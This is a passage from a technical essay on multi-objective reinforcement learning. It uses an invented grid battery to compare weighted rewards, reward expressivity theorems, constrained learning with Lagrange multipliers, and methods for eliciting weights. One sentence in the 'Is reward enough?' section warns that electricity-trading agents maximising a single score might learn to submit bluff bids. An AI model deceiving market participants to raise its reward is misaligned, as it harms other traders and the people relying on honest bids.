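In the second task, where the controller collects three kinds of object in a building with four rooms, the ranking was reversed. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4, compared with 49 for Chebyshev distance. It also found three more policies (12 against 9 in the paper's table, 14 against 11 in its text). Both methods used 64 weightings, so most training runs added no new policy. Shah and Jeewa could not use Pareto Q-learning here because it stores values for every combination of situation and action, and this task had too many combinations. The tasks are small, but the results suggest that a designer should try a weighted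 sum before assuming that a more expressive function will do better.

### Is reward enough?

The wider debate is about whether a single number could ever be enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) focus mainly on intelligence. They propose that abilities such as perception, language and social skill arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a complicated world. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. Their main example from computing is AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

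Silver and colleagues' argument hardly depends on the choice of reward. They suggest that even an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to use tools, persuade people and build a company. They treat learning with several objectives as just a special case.

*Scalar reward is not enough*, the reply, treats several objectives as the general case, because a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry. It accepts that a single reward may produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation. Its technical objection is that a weighted combination cannot reach policies in a dent in the Pareto front, and that no single number can represent strict priorities, under which any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any amount of revenue.

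Another objection is that an agent that has seen only the combined score lacks the information to adapt when people's priorities change, whereas one that has learned about each objective separately can adapt almost at once. Animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst and pain, whose importance varies with circumstances. An agent with a single reward might develop something similar, but the reply argues that building in separate objectives is more practical. It also warns that maximizing a single number without restriction is dangerous. In a local electricity market, for example, trading agents might learn to submit bluff bids because these raise their score.

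The two sides are partly answering different questions. Even if almost any reward produces intelligence, as the pebble example suggests, that doesn't mean almost any reward produces the behaviour people want. A battery company needs a controller that behaves as it wants, and for that purpose the argument about changing priorities is the most relevant, because the value of wear can halve within a few years, as it may have done for batteries in Texas.

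They do disagree directly about what one number can represent. The reply accepts that it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Whether it can also represent attitudes to risk, as Silver and colleagues claim, depends on what the reward can depend on. If the company calculates the whole day's utility at midnight and pays it as a single reward, and the controller's inputs include its running totals, one number can express the threshold function, the product or any other function of the day's results. If the reward must be calculated for each hour separately, one number can't express every such function.

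### What a reward per step can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers rewards that depend only on the current state and action. In the paper, such a reward expresses a goal if it ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. Theorem 1 states that if any single reward of this kind expresses a goal with several objectives, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards expresses it too. Goals that aren't equivalent to a weighted sum therefore can't be expressed by a single reward of this kind.

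They apply the theorem to four common kinds of goal:

- strict priorities, where the second objective only breaks ties in the first
- making the worst-performing objective as good as possible
- meeting as many thresholds as possible
- maximising one objective while another stays above a minimum

No reward per step can express any of these, apart from trivial cases such as a minimum that every policy meets.

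The definition is demanding because the reward must rank every policy correctly. If it only had to rank the right policy first, a suitable reward would exist for any fixed rule that picks a single action in each situation. For the battery's middle policy, the designer could give a bonus whenever the controller does what that policy would do. But the designer would need to know the policy in advance, which would leave little to learn. Skalse and Abate require the full ranking because training rarely finds the very best policy, so the order of the others matters too.

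They compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose that each member, and the group as a whole, judges gambles by their average utility, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. If the battery's owner, maintenance team and neighbours accept these conditions, their joint utility function must be a weighted sum, but they still have to choose the weights.

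A second theorem concerns risk. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curved function to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new per-step reward can produce totals that match a curved function of the old totals on every conceivable run. Such a reward may exist for a particular system, but the designer would need to know that system in detail, and the reward would no longer work in another.

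Their last class of goals concerns what a controller could do rather than what it does. For example, the battery must always be able to restart the local grid after a blackout. For a given battery and grid, the designer can work out which charge levels are sufficient and penalise the rest, but if the hardware changes, the same reward may penalise the wrong levels.

### Five conditions

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues give five axioms, or conditions on people's preferences, that are necessary and sufficient for a suitable reward to exist. They have also written the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check it. The table gives invented examples of goals that break each condition.

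| Condition | Meaning | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | People can compare any two outcomes, if only to call them equal | The neighbours refuse to compare sleep with money |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not go round in a circle | Majority votes prefer hard to middle, middle to gentle and gentle to hard |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same third one does not change which is better | Average wear must not exceed 5 units a day |
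| Continuity | Some mix of the best and worst outcomes is as good as the one in between | No revenue justifies any risk of fire, however small |
| Temporal indifference | The same first step changes the gap between two futures only by a discount factor | A noisy night is acceptable only after a quiet one |

The limit on wear shows how a reasonable goal can break independence. Resting is better than hard cycling, which causes 10 units of wear and exceeds the limit. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the battery rests (tails) or follows one of these two policies (heads). With hard cycling on heads, the battery averages 500 euros and 5 units of wear, which is within the limit and better than always resting. The preference has reversed, although both policies were mixed with the same chance of resting.

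If all five conditions hold, the utility of a run that begins with step $t$ and continues with history $h$ is

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This is the usual discounted total, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), the theorem also extends earlier work to controllers that see only part of the system and remember its history.

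Goals that break the last condition are often the easiest to fix. If the controller can observe whether last night was quiet, an ordinary reward can penalise the second of two noisy nights. For small systems that the designer knows completely, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a reward can express a task and, if so, construct that reward.

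### Is there a better general form?

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal and proved, for every pair, whether each can express everything the other can. They found none that was both easy to optimise and more expressive than all the practical alternatives. Temporal logic, for example, states rules such as "always keep the charge above 20%", and can express some goals that no per-step reward can. But when neither the system nor the policies involve chance, each policy either keeps the rule or breaks it, so temporal logic cannot rank three policies in strict order.

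With enough objectives, the utility of the average can express every goal that the average utility can, and others as well. But this may require one objective for every possible transition, or 100,000 for a crude battery model with 100 states and 10 actions. Subramani and colleagues also assume that policies depend only on the current state, and they do not study how hard each form is to optimise.

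One kind of goal defeats even a reward that sees the whole day. Suppose the grid operator wants the battery's reserve to work on at least 95% of days and does not care about anything beyond that. A score $s$ for a good day and $f$ for a bad one would have to make 95% and 99% equally good:

$$0.95s + 0.05f = 0.99s + 0.01f$$

This holds only if $s = f$, in which case a reserve that never works would score just as well. The operator can state this goal directly as a limit.

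## When should an objective be a limit instead of a weight?

The grid operator's 95% rule is a limit, a bound that an objective must respect. Emissions permits, warranties and safety rules often take the same form. The designer chooses one objective to maximise and sets a limit on each of the others:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every } k$$

Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_k(\pi)$ is the expected total or average of cost $k$, and $d_k$ is its limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process.

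Suppose the company caps the invented battery's average wear at 5 units a day. Of the three policies, only the gentle one meets the cap, and it earns nothing. The best plan alternates hard and gentle days, as in the previous section. It averages exactly 5 units of wear a day and earns 500 euros.

### Turning the limit into a price

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge for wear above the limit and give credit for wear below it. The resulting score is called the Lagrangian:

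$$L = \text{revenue} - \lambda\,(\text{wear} - 5)$$

The price $\lambda$, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier.

| Policy | $\lambda = 80$ | $\lambda = 100$ | $\lambda = 120$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cycling | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Middle | 320 | 300 | 280 |
| Gentle | 400 | 500 | 600 |
| Best score | 600 | 500 | 600 |

A plan that respects the cap never scores less than its revenue, because the second term is then zero or a credit. The best score at any $\lambda$ is therefore at least as high as the most the battery can earn within the cap. The best score is lowest at $\lambda = 100$, where it is 500. No plan within the cap can therefore earn more than 500, which is exactly what alternating earns.

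The multiplier at this point is also the shadow price, the gain in revenue from relaxing the limit by one unit. With a cap of 6, the battery could cycle hard on six days in ten and earn 600 euros, 100 more than before. With a cap of 10 or more, the limit no longer restricts anything and the shadow price is zero. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calculates a shadow price for emissions from a factory that uses either dirty energy (cost 2, emissions 3.0 tons per unit) or clean energy (cost 5, emissions 0.5 tons per unit). Switching to clean energy costs 3 more per unit and avoids 2.5 tons, so the shadow price is 1.20 per ton.

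Shadow prices let people check whether a limit is too strict or too loose. If the battery's owner values a unit of wear at 50 euros, a cap of 5 units is too strict, because one more unit would earn 100 euros. If the maintenance team is right that a unit costs 120 euros, the cap is too loose. An emissions cap has a shadow price in euros per tonne, which people can compare with the carbon prices discussed earlier.

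### How training adjusts the multiplier

Nobody has to know the shadow price in advance. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current multiplier and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{wear} - 5)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The price rises while wear is above the limit and falls while it is below. With $\eta = 3$ and a start at zero, each round of hard cycling adds 15. After seven such rounds the multiplier reaches 105, and resting becomes the best policy. That lowers it to 90, hard cycling is best again, and the rounds alternate from then on.

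Wear averages exactly 5 units over these later rounds, but no single round has the right policy. If the engineers stop training and install the latest policy, the battery will either cycle hard every day or never run. Fixing the multiplier at 100 does not help, because every mix of hard and gentle days then scores 500. A fixed weight alone therefore cannot produce the even mix.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that this happens in very simple tasks. In their example, a robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. With any fixed weights, it either neglects a region or has no reason to prefer one policy to another. They instead train a policy for every value of the multiplier, then keep updating the multiplier during operation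 so that it tracks how far the controller has fallen behind on each requirement. They prove that the long-run averages then meet the limits, with a return close to the best possible.

The ordinary method is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy just because the lowest best score equals the best achievable return, although *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that it is. In the battery example, both numbers are 500, but the correct multiplier does not determine how often the controller should rest. In the factory example, the exact solution also chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one situation. The learned policy only approximated this with a fixed choice, and its multiplier settled at 1.40 instead of 1.20.

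### Averages, daily limits and strict priorities

A limit on the average allows bad days if there are enough good ones, unlike a limit on every day or every step. A strict priority ordering differs from both because the second objective only breaks ties in the first.

| Rule for the battery | Best plan | Revenue per day | Wear per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wear at most 5 | Alternate hard and gentle | 500 | 5 |
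| Wear at most 8 every day | Middle | 400 | 6 |
| Wear at most 5 every day | Gentle | 0 | 0 |
| Least wear first, then revenue | Gentle | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue first, then least wear | Hard cycling | 1,000 | 10 |

Multipliers normally enforce limits only on average. To enforce a limit at every step, designers often block or correct forbidden actions. Werner and Kumar build such a correction into their plant model so that a battery stays within its charge and power limits. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a study of mobile phone networks, gives each base station an energy budget and switches the station off when too little is left. This keeps every run within budget, whereas the multipliers in the same study limit only the expected cost. A battery with a yearly wear budget could work the same way, though it might have to sit idle in December, when prices are highest.

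In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a rule that overrides unsafe actions produced no violations by construction. With a learned multiplier, violation rates were 7.95% for a simulated pendulum and 35.40% for a simulated quadrotor drone, and both rates were higher at the end of training. An override still depends on recognising unsafe actions in time.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning methods for strict priorities. It recommends them when people want a system to be as safe as possible but can't set a sensible limit because they don't know what level of safety is achievable. The drawback appeared in a test where a controller had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and the safest learner earned no reward. In another test, at a busy road junction, cars trained with every method collided about as often as a car that acted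 at random, but the methods still improved on the second objective.

A softer version treats every action that passes a threshold on the first objective as good enough, then chooses among those actions by the second objective. With a threshold of 8 units a day, it would select the battery's middle policy. If no action passes, it picks the one that does best on the first objective, so the controller always has an action to take. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes this method but warns that the choice of threshold may be arbitrary.

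### Specifying behaviour by how often it happens

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limits are useful for designing rewards, not only for safety. They trained a video game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried weights, with seven values for each requirement.

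| Requirements | Weight settings tried | Settings that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | Several |
| 2 | 49 | 2 |
| 3 | 343 | 0 |

Each requirement was then stated as a limit on how often something happens, and the multipliers were found during training. A designer can choose "99% of the time" without knowing how the reward is scaled, whereas choosing a weight without knowing this is much harder. Each requirement worked on its own, but with five at once, the character met them all and stopped trying to reach the goal. Adding another requirement, that it reach the goal in 99% of attempts, solved this. The method also worked with four requirements in a larger, more realistic game world.

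The comparison is somewhat biased towards limits, because a search over seven values per weight is coarse and each of those runs had 3 million training steps, compared with 10 million for the experiments with five limits. But every added weight multiplies the number of combinations to search, while an added limit gives training only one more multiplier to adjust.

### Recent work on buildings and grids

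Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of limits and weights so far in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump, and treated the comfortable temperature range either as a limit or as a weighted term in the cost. They measured discomfort in kelvin-hours, where one kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the range. The table gives averages over three two-week tests. SAC and DDPG are standard learning algorithms.

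| Controller | Comfort treated as | Energy (kWh per m²) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | Weight of 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| Model predictive control | Limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | Weight of 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| SAC | Limit | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Weight of 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| DDPG | Limit | 2.76 | 12.7 |
| Conventional controller | Temperature target | 2.50 | 59.1 |

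The limit increased energy use by 7% with model predictive control and by about 30% with learning. The small improvement in comfort for DDPG was well within the variation between training runs. With a weight of 2, energy use differed by at most 2% between the three methods, so the form of the objective mattered more than the algorithm.

The last improvements in comfort took the most energy. At low weights, avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort took at most 0.003 kWh per square metre, or about 0.6 kWh for the whole house. Going from a weight of 2 to the limit took 13 kWh per kelvin-hour avoided with model predictive control and 75 kWh with DDPG. Few households would choose to use that much energy if they saw the figure.

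Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, let the user set a budget for average discomfort in advance. Their controller tracks discomfort, widening the permitted temperature range when it is under budget and narrowing the range when it is over. They tested the controller for three six-day periods in an occupied Swiss home. With budgets of 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20 °C, average discomfort was 0.06, 0.11 and 0.11 °C. The last test fell in mild weather, when the house stayed warm with hardly any heating. With weights of 50, 5 and 1 in place of budgets, average discomfort was 0.02, 0.06 and 0.21 °C, which nobody could have predicted from the weights.

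In simulation, a budget of 0.02 °C reduced energy use by 31.9% and discomfort by 36.2% compared with the default controller. But the weighted controllers in the same test saved about as much energy and slightly more at similar levels of discomfort. The benefit of the budget is that people get the level of comfort they asked for.

Tests for grid controllers can also keep limits separate from the objective. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated transmission grid in which the reward counts only operating cost. Overloaded lines and shortfalls of reserve capacity are tracked separately from the reward and from each other, so engineers can see which safety limit a low-cost policy breaks.

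### Objections and replies

A limit may be impossible to meet. In the Brussels house, a test could begin outside the comfortable range, and the heat pump could not cool, so some discomfort was unavoidable. The multiplier therefore rose in every training run until it reached the researchers' maximum of 100. That maximum determined the trade-off, so the limit acted as a large weight. When Roy and colleagues required their character never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing and training collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they always add up to less than 1.

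Another remedy is to penalise only the excess over the limit, at a rate above the shadow price. If the battery's owner deducts 150 euros for each unit of average wear above 5, each extra unit earns 100 euros but costs 150, so the best plan is still to alternate. If the limit becomes impossible to meet, the controller keeps the excess small instead of failing. Liebeskind and colleagues used this method for model predictive control. The method still requires a rough idea of the shadow price.

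A limit also does not reward a controller for doing better than required. In the simulations of Shi and Jones, raising the discomfort budget from 0.08 to 0.20 °C increased discomfort by a factor of 2.5 but saved only about 3% more energy. The controller used the whole budget because its objective did not reward comfort within it. Adding a small weight on discomfort below the limit fixes this, and so does tightening the limit when its shadow price is low.

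Finally, multipliers can be unstable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy breaks the limit if the multiplier reacts too slowly, and becomes too cautious if it reacts too strongly. With a step size of 0.1 instead of 3, the battery would cycle hard for 200 rounds before the multiplier reached 100. The ordinary update only adds up past violations. One remedy is PID control, which also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports less oscillation with a more elaborate controller for the multiplier, though only in simulation. The problem is worse when each situation has its own multiplier. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a network that learns these multipliers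 can penalise safe situations near a hazard and stop applying penalties that are still needed.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) turns strict limits on voltage and current into a weighted safety objective because the limits left the controller too little room to explore. That may be reasonable during training, but the equipment's real limits still apply afterwards, so something else has to enforce them.

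### Choosing between them

The choice depends mainly on how harm grows. If each unit does about as much damage as the last, as with carbon dioxide, a weight fits better because no particular total is an obvious place to set a limit. The same is true of battery wear if the owner just pays for a replacement eventually. If the harm jumps at some point, as when a warranty lapses or a cell overheats, a limit fits better.

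A limit should cover the same period as the rule or harm behind it. If an emissions permit is yearly, the limit should apply to the yearly total, because a daily limit would be needlessly expensive. A strict daily cap on wear would also stop a battery from working hard on the few days that bring in much of its revenue. The battery's cells must stay at a safe temperature at every moment, so the company should enforce that limit with an override and not rely on a multiplier.

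If nobody knows what is achievable, a designer can start with a priority ordering or a range of weights, see what the best results look like, and then set the limit. Many objectives need both a limit and a weight. The neighbours might accept a legal limit on noise at night, but with no weight on noise as well, the controller could run the fans up to that limit every night, even to gain only a few cents.

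## How should the weights be chosen?

A company can choose the weights first and train one controller with them, or it can train many controllers, compare what they achieve, and pick one. Choosing the weights first takes less computing, but people then have to judge trade-offs before they know which ones are possible. To keep the comparison simple, we assume the battery's owner decides alone.

### Market prices and past choices

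Where a market price exists, the owner can often use it. For example, an owner who plans to replace the battery can work out the cost of wear from the replacement cost, as described earlier. For noise, or for the trouble a breakdown causes, the owner has to judge how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) calls this a value trade-off and identifies 12 mistakes that people frequently make with such judgements.

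Weights can also be inferred from the owner's past choices. Suppose the owner ran the battery hard on a day when this was expected to earn 900 euros and rested it on a day when running it hard would have earned 600, with 10 units of wear at stake each time. If both choices were deliberate, the owner puts the cost of a unit of wear between 60 and 90 euros. But an owner who didn't know how much damage hard cycling does will seem not to mind it, and a controller with weights inferred from those choices will repeat the mistake.

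### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, an analyst shows the owner the worst and best results on each objective, here 0 and 1,000 euros of revenue, and 10 and 0 units of wear. The owner imagines a day with the worst result on both, decides whether improving revenue or wear from worst to best matters more, and estimates how many times more.

Suppose the owner answers that the swing in wear matters 1.5 times as much as the swing in revenue. Avoiding 10 units of wear is then worth 1,500 euros, or 150 euros per unit. At this price, the gentle policy scores highest with 0, while hard cycling and the middle policy both score −500.

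Now suppose the analyst had shown a range of 0 to 20 units, perhaps because the list included a harsher policy, and the owner had still answered 1.5. Each unit would then cost only 75 euros, and hard cycling would win with a score of 250. In general, an answer of $m$ implies

$$\text{price of a unit of wear} = m \times \frac{\text{range of revenue}}{\text{range of wear}}$$

so an owner whose views have not changed should double the answer to 3 when the range of wear doubles. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a piece of UK government guidance, describes swing weighting as the critical element of such comparisons because it takes account of the difference between the best and worst options.

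### Do people adjust to the range?

People usually adjust their weights too little when the range of an attribute changes. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experiments in which participants changed their weights less than the theory requires with both of the methods tested. The adjustment was measured with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 for a full adjustment and 0 for none. Monat (2009) reviewed the literature in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* and found a mean index of 0.34 in two separate studies. In five of six experiments by another team, the range had no effect on the weights.

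How the analyst asks makes a large difference. Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) compared three methods: rating importance directly, swing weighting, and trade-off questions, in which people adjust one amount until two options seem equally good. The table takes the index values that Monat reports and applies them to the invented owner, who priced wear at 150 euros a unit with the narrower range and now sees the wider one.

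| Method or study | Index | Answer for the wider range | Price of a unit (euros) | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adjustment | 1 | 3.0 | 150 | Gentle |
| Trade-off questions | 0.63 to 0.78 | 2.4 to 2.7 | 122 to 134 | Gentle |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 2.4 | 122 | Gentle |
| Mean of two studies | 0.34 | 2.0 | 101 | Gentle, barely |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 1.7 | 84 | Hard |
| No adjustment | 0 | 1.5 | 75 | Hard |

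The decision changes when the index falls below one third. Swing weighting would probably still lead this owner to the right decision, though with a price about a fifth too low. But individual results in these studies ranged from 0.07 to 0.78, so the analyst should ask about both ranges, convert each answer into euros per unit, and show the owner any discrepancy.

Trade-off questions do slightly better but have their own bias. With three or more objectives, the analyst usually compares each one with the same reference objective. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) gave 336 people a choice of apartments and found that the weights depended on whether the reference was the most or the least important attribute. Using both as references reduced the bias. For the battery, the analyst could ask the owner both how many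 euros would make up for an extra unit of wear and how much wear they would accept for another 100 euros.

### Pairwise comparison

In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare objectives two at a time. Suppose the owner considers revenue twice as important as wear, wear three times as important as emissions, and revenue four times as important as emissions. One way to turn these answers into weights is to take the geometric mean of each objective's ratios, including a 1 for its comparison with itself. For revenue this is $(1 \times 2 \times 4)^{1/3} = 2$. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.56 for revenue, 0.32 for wear and 0.12 for emissions.

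The extra question is useful because it exposes inconsistency. The first two answers imply that revenue is six times as important as emissions, but the answer to the extra question was four. The problem is that "important" doesn't refer to any particular amount. These weights imply a price of 57 euros per unit of wear if wear ranges from 0 to 10 units, but 29 euros if it ranges from 0 to 20.

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that the method's rankings are arbitrary when people weight the objectives independently of the options. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight in the analytic hierarchy process*, tested a version meant to fix this, in which people work from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. Its weights still responded significantly less to each objective's range than weights from swing weighting or trade-off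 questions did. Pairwise comparison is therefore a poor way to set reward weights unless each question states the amounts involved.

The choice of method affects the weights in other ways too. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001) had each participant use five methods, including these, and noted that earlier studies had obtained different weights from different methods.

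### Normalised rewards

Engineers can make the range error without interviewing anyone, because they often rescale each objective to run from 0 to 1 before weighting it. With the narrower range of wear, weights of 0.4 on revenue and 0.6 on wear imply a price of 150 euros per unit of wear. If a later batch of simulations includes a day with 20 units of wear and the engineers rescale to fit, the price drops to 75 euros. The weights in the code are still 0.4 and 0.6, so a colleague who checks them will not see that the price has changed.

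Monat illustrates this error with a buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars on the list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Rescaling stretches this trivial difference across the full 0 to 10 scale, so the cheapest car scores 7.0 and the most expensive scores 3.0, even though the most expensive is better in every other respect. Fully adjusting the weights puts the most expensive car first with 8.2, but with the partial adjustment typical of swing weighting, the cheapest still wins narrowly.

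His remedy is to set the ends of each scale at what the decision-maker considers terrible and excellent, regardless of the options available, and then ask about importance. In three experiments, this did better than the usual approach twice and equally well once. He concedes that nobody has verified that people have such endpoints in mind when they talk about importance. A simpler safeguard for a reward function is for the designer to write the price, such as 150 euros per unit of wear, next to each weight and recalculate the weight whenever the scale changes.

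### Choosing from computed policies

With the other approach, the owner sees results before stating any preference. Liu, Reed and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning Framework for Microgrid Energy Management*, tested this in a simulation of Cornell University's heat and power plant. The objectives were cost, emissions and waste heat. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly varied a population of small neural networks and kept those that no other network dominated. It needed no weights, and it can find policies that no choice of weights would produce. The algorithm found 186 policies for winter and 109 for summer, and the researchers picked one low-emission policy for each season.

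| | Cost (dollars a day) | Emissions (tonnes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Winter, existing operation | 15,784 | 190 |
| Winter, chosen policy | 15,201 | 151 |
| Summer, existing operation | 10,025 | 205 |
| Summer, chosen policy | 9,902 | 155 |

Cutting emissions by 20% to 25% from existing operation saved a little money and reduced waste heat. Costs rise only with further cuts, once the plant is on the Pareto front, and the study does not give the cost per tonne of those cuts. The actual emissions savings may be smaller, because the plant generates less electricity on campus under the chosen policies. The study counts grid electricity at the region's average emission rate, but the marginal rate may be higher.

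The result also shows the danger of inferring weights from past choices. The plant's old operating policy was worse on all three objectives than the chosen policies, so no positive weights would make it the best option. An analyst who inferred the operators' weights from their records would have mistaken the effects of poor information for a preference.

*Strategic Investment Decision Making for Value Creation in Energy Transition* (Cheraghi, Bratvold and colleagues, 2026) simulates an energy company that divides its budget each year until 2050 between oil and gas, renewables, and carbon capture. The company's objectives are profit (weighted 0.55), the social cost of its carbon dioxide (0.20) and a strong position in the renewables market (0.25). The researchers set these weights by swing weighting, without a real decision-maker. They then trained the controller under 15 weightings, all the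 combinations of three weights in steps of 0.25 that sum to 1.

Across the resulting policies, each tonne of emissions avoided cost an average of 57 dollars in net present value (future cash flows, discounted to today). The price was 44 dollars a tonne where emissions were high and 110 where they were already low. A company can compare these prices directly with the estimated harm from a tonne, without having to rate how important carbon is. The study assumes a harm of 70 dollars a tonne, which its discounting reduces to between about 55 and 69 over the period. A company that accepts this estimate should make the 44-dollar cuts and stop before the 110-dollar ones.

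The study's researchers did not use the 70 dollars this way in their own weights. They converted all three objectives into dollars, then rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and weighted the results. A dollar of climate damage therefore no longer counts the same as a dollar of profit, and how much it counts depends on the ranges used for rescaling. Without the rescaling, they would have needed weights only if the company wanted to value climate damage above or below the estimate.

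### Finding and showing the front

People can choose only from the policies that the algorithm finds. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management*, Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues (2025) simulated monthly releases from four dams on the Nile over 20 years. The four objectives were irrigation in Egypt, irrigation in Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and hydropower in Ethiopia. A specialised search method, similar to the one used for Cornell, found 327 policies. Three learning algorithms designed for several objectives found 41, 51 and 9 policies, and reached 68%, 10% and 1% of the search method's hypervolume.

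The specialised method may have had a computing advantage. It ran 20,000 evaluations, and if each covered all 240 months, it used 24 times as many simulated months as the learning algorithms. The researchers chose both amounts after checking that results had levelled off. Even so, a negotiator who saw only the nine policies could wrongly conclude that no good compromise exists. The study compares algorithms and does not report how large the trade-offs are, such as how much irrigation Egypt would lose for a given gain in Ethiopian hydropower.

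The way people explore a front can also bias them. Sun and colleagues describe a 1997 production-scheduling experiment by Buchanan and Corner. The starting point significantly affected people's final choice when a method led them step by step from a fixed solution, but not when they could search freely. Charts may also bring back the range problem. The cost axis on Cornell's winter chart runs from 14,400 to 15,800 dollars, so a saving of less than 4% covers two fifths of it. Listing each policy's results in plain units beside the chart would help.

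### Weights that are simply set

Many designers choose weights without questioning a decision-maker or computing a Pareto front. In *Towards Affordable Energy*, Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a simulated electricity supplier that gives households bill credits for using less power at critical times. The reward weights the supplier's revenue at 0.3, customers' costs at 0.5 and grid stress at 0.2, with an optional weight of 0.3 on the risk of very high bills. The paper simply sets these values for its experiments, and users of the simulator can change them.

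The weights can't be read as shares of importance, because revenue and costs are in dollars per household, while stress is an index from 0 to 1. A rise in stress from 0 to 1 counts as much as 40 cents of a household's costs. An average household in the simulation pays about 30 cents for an hour's electricity, so in an ordinary hour stress can outweigh the entire bill, even though it has the smallest weight. When the wholesale price reaches its cap of $9.50 per kWh, however, the supplier loses about $19 per household in an hour, and stress hardly matters.

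The weights also let the controller gain by paying credits even when nobody uses less electricity, because each dollar of credit moves from the supplier, where it counts 0.3, to customers, where it counts 0.5. The daily credit budget therefore has to limit these payments. To protect customers, the researchers recommend weighting customers' costs at least as heavily as revenue. Equal weights would remove the gain from moving money.

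### How many objectives can people compare?

Analysts sometimes weight a great many objectives. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) cites a study for the US Air Force that scored 43 proposed systems on 134 attributes. The study doesn't show that anyone can keep 134 trade-offs in mind. Swing weighting would take 133 comparisons with a single reference attribute, and comparing every pair would take 8,911, although sorting the attributes into groups reduces the number.

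Long lists may also encourage people to spread the weights evenly. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (2021) examines this tendency in five methods, including swing weighting and the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose the battery's designer lists revenue, cycling wear and ageing at rest as three separate objectives. An owner who weights them equally unintentionally gives wear two thirds of the total weight.

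Computing the front does not avoid the problem. If the weights vary in steps of 0.25, three objectives need 15 training runs, four need 35 and five need 70. Adding objectives also puts more policies on the front. Among 100 policies with random, unrelated results, on average about 5 are undominated on two objectives, 14 on three and 28 on four. With two objectives, people can read from the slope of a curve how much of one they must give up to gain more of the other, but with three, that amount may also depend on the third. In the investment study, some policies that put most weight on cutting emissions led to a strong position in renewables and others to none.

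A designer can often shorten the list of objectives that need weights. An objective that barely differs between the available policies needs no weight for that choice, however much people care about it. For example, emissions are equal for all three of the battery's policies in the first table, so the owner can leave them out of the comparison until a new policy would change them. Other objectives may work better as limits than as weighted terms.

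### Testing and revising the weights

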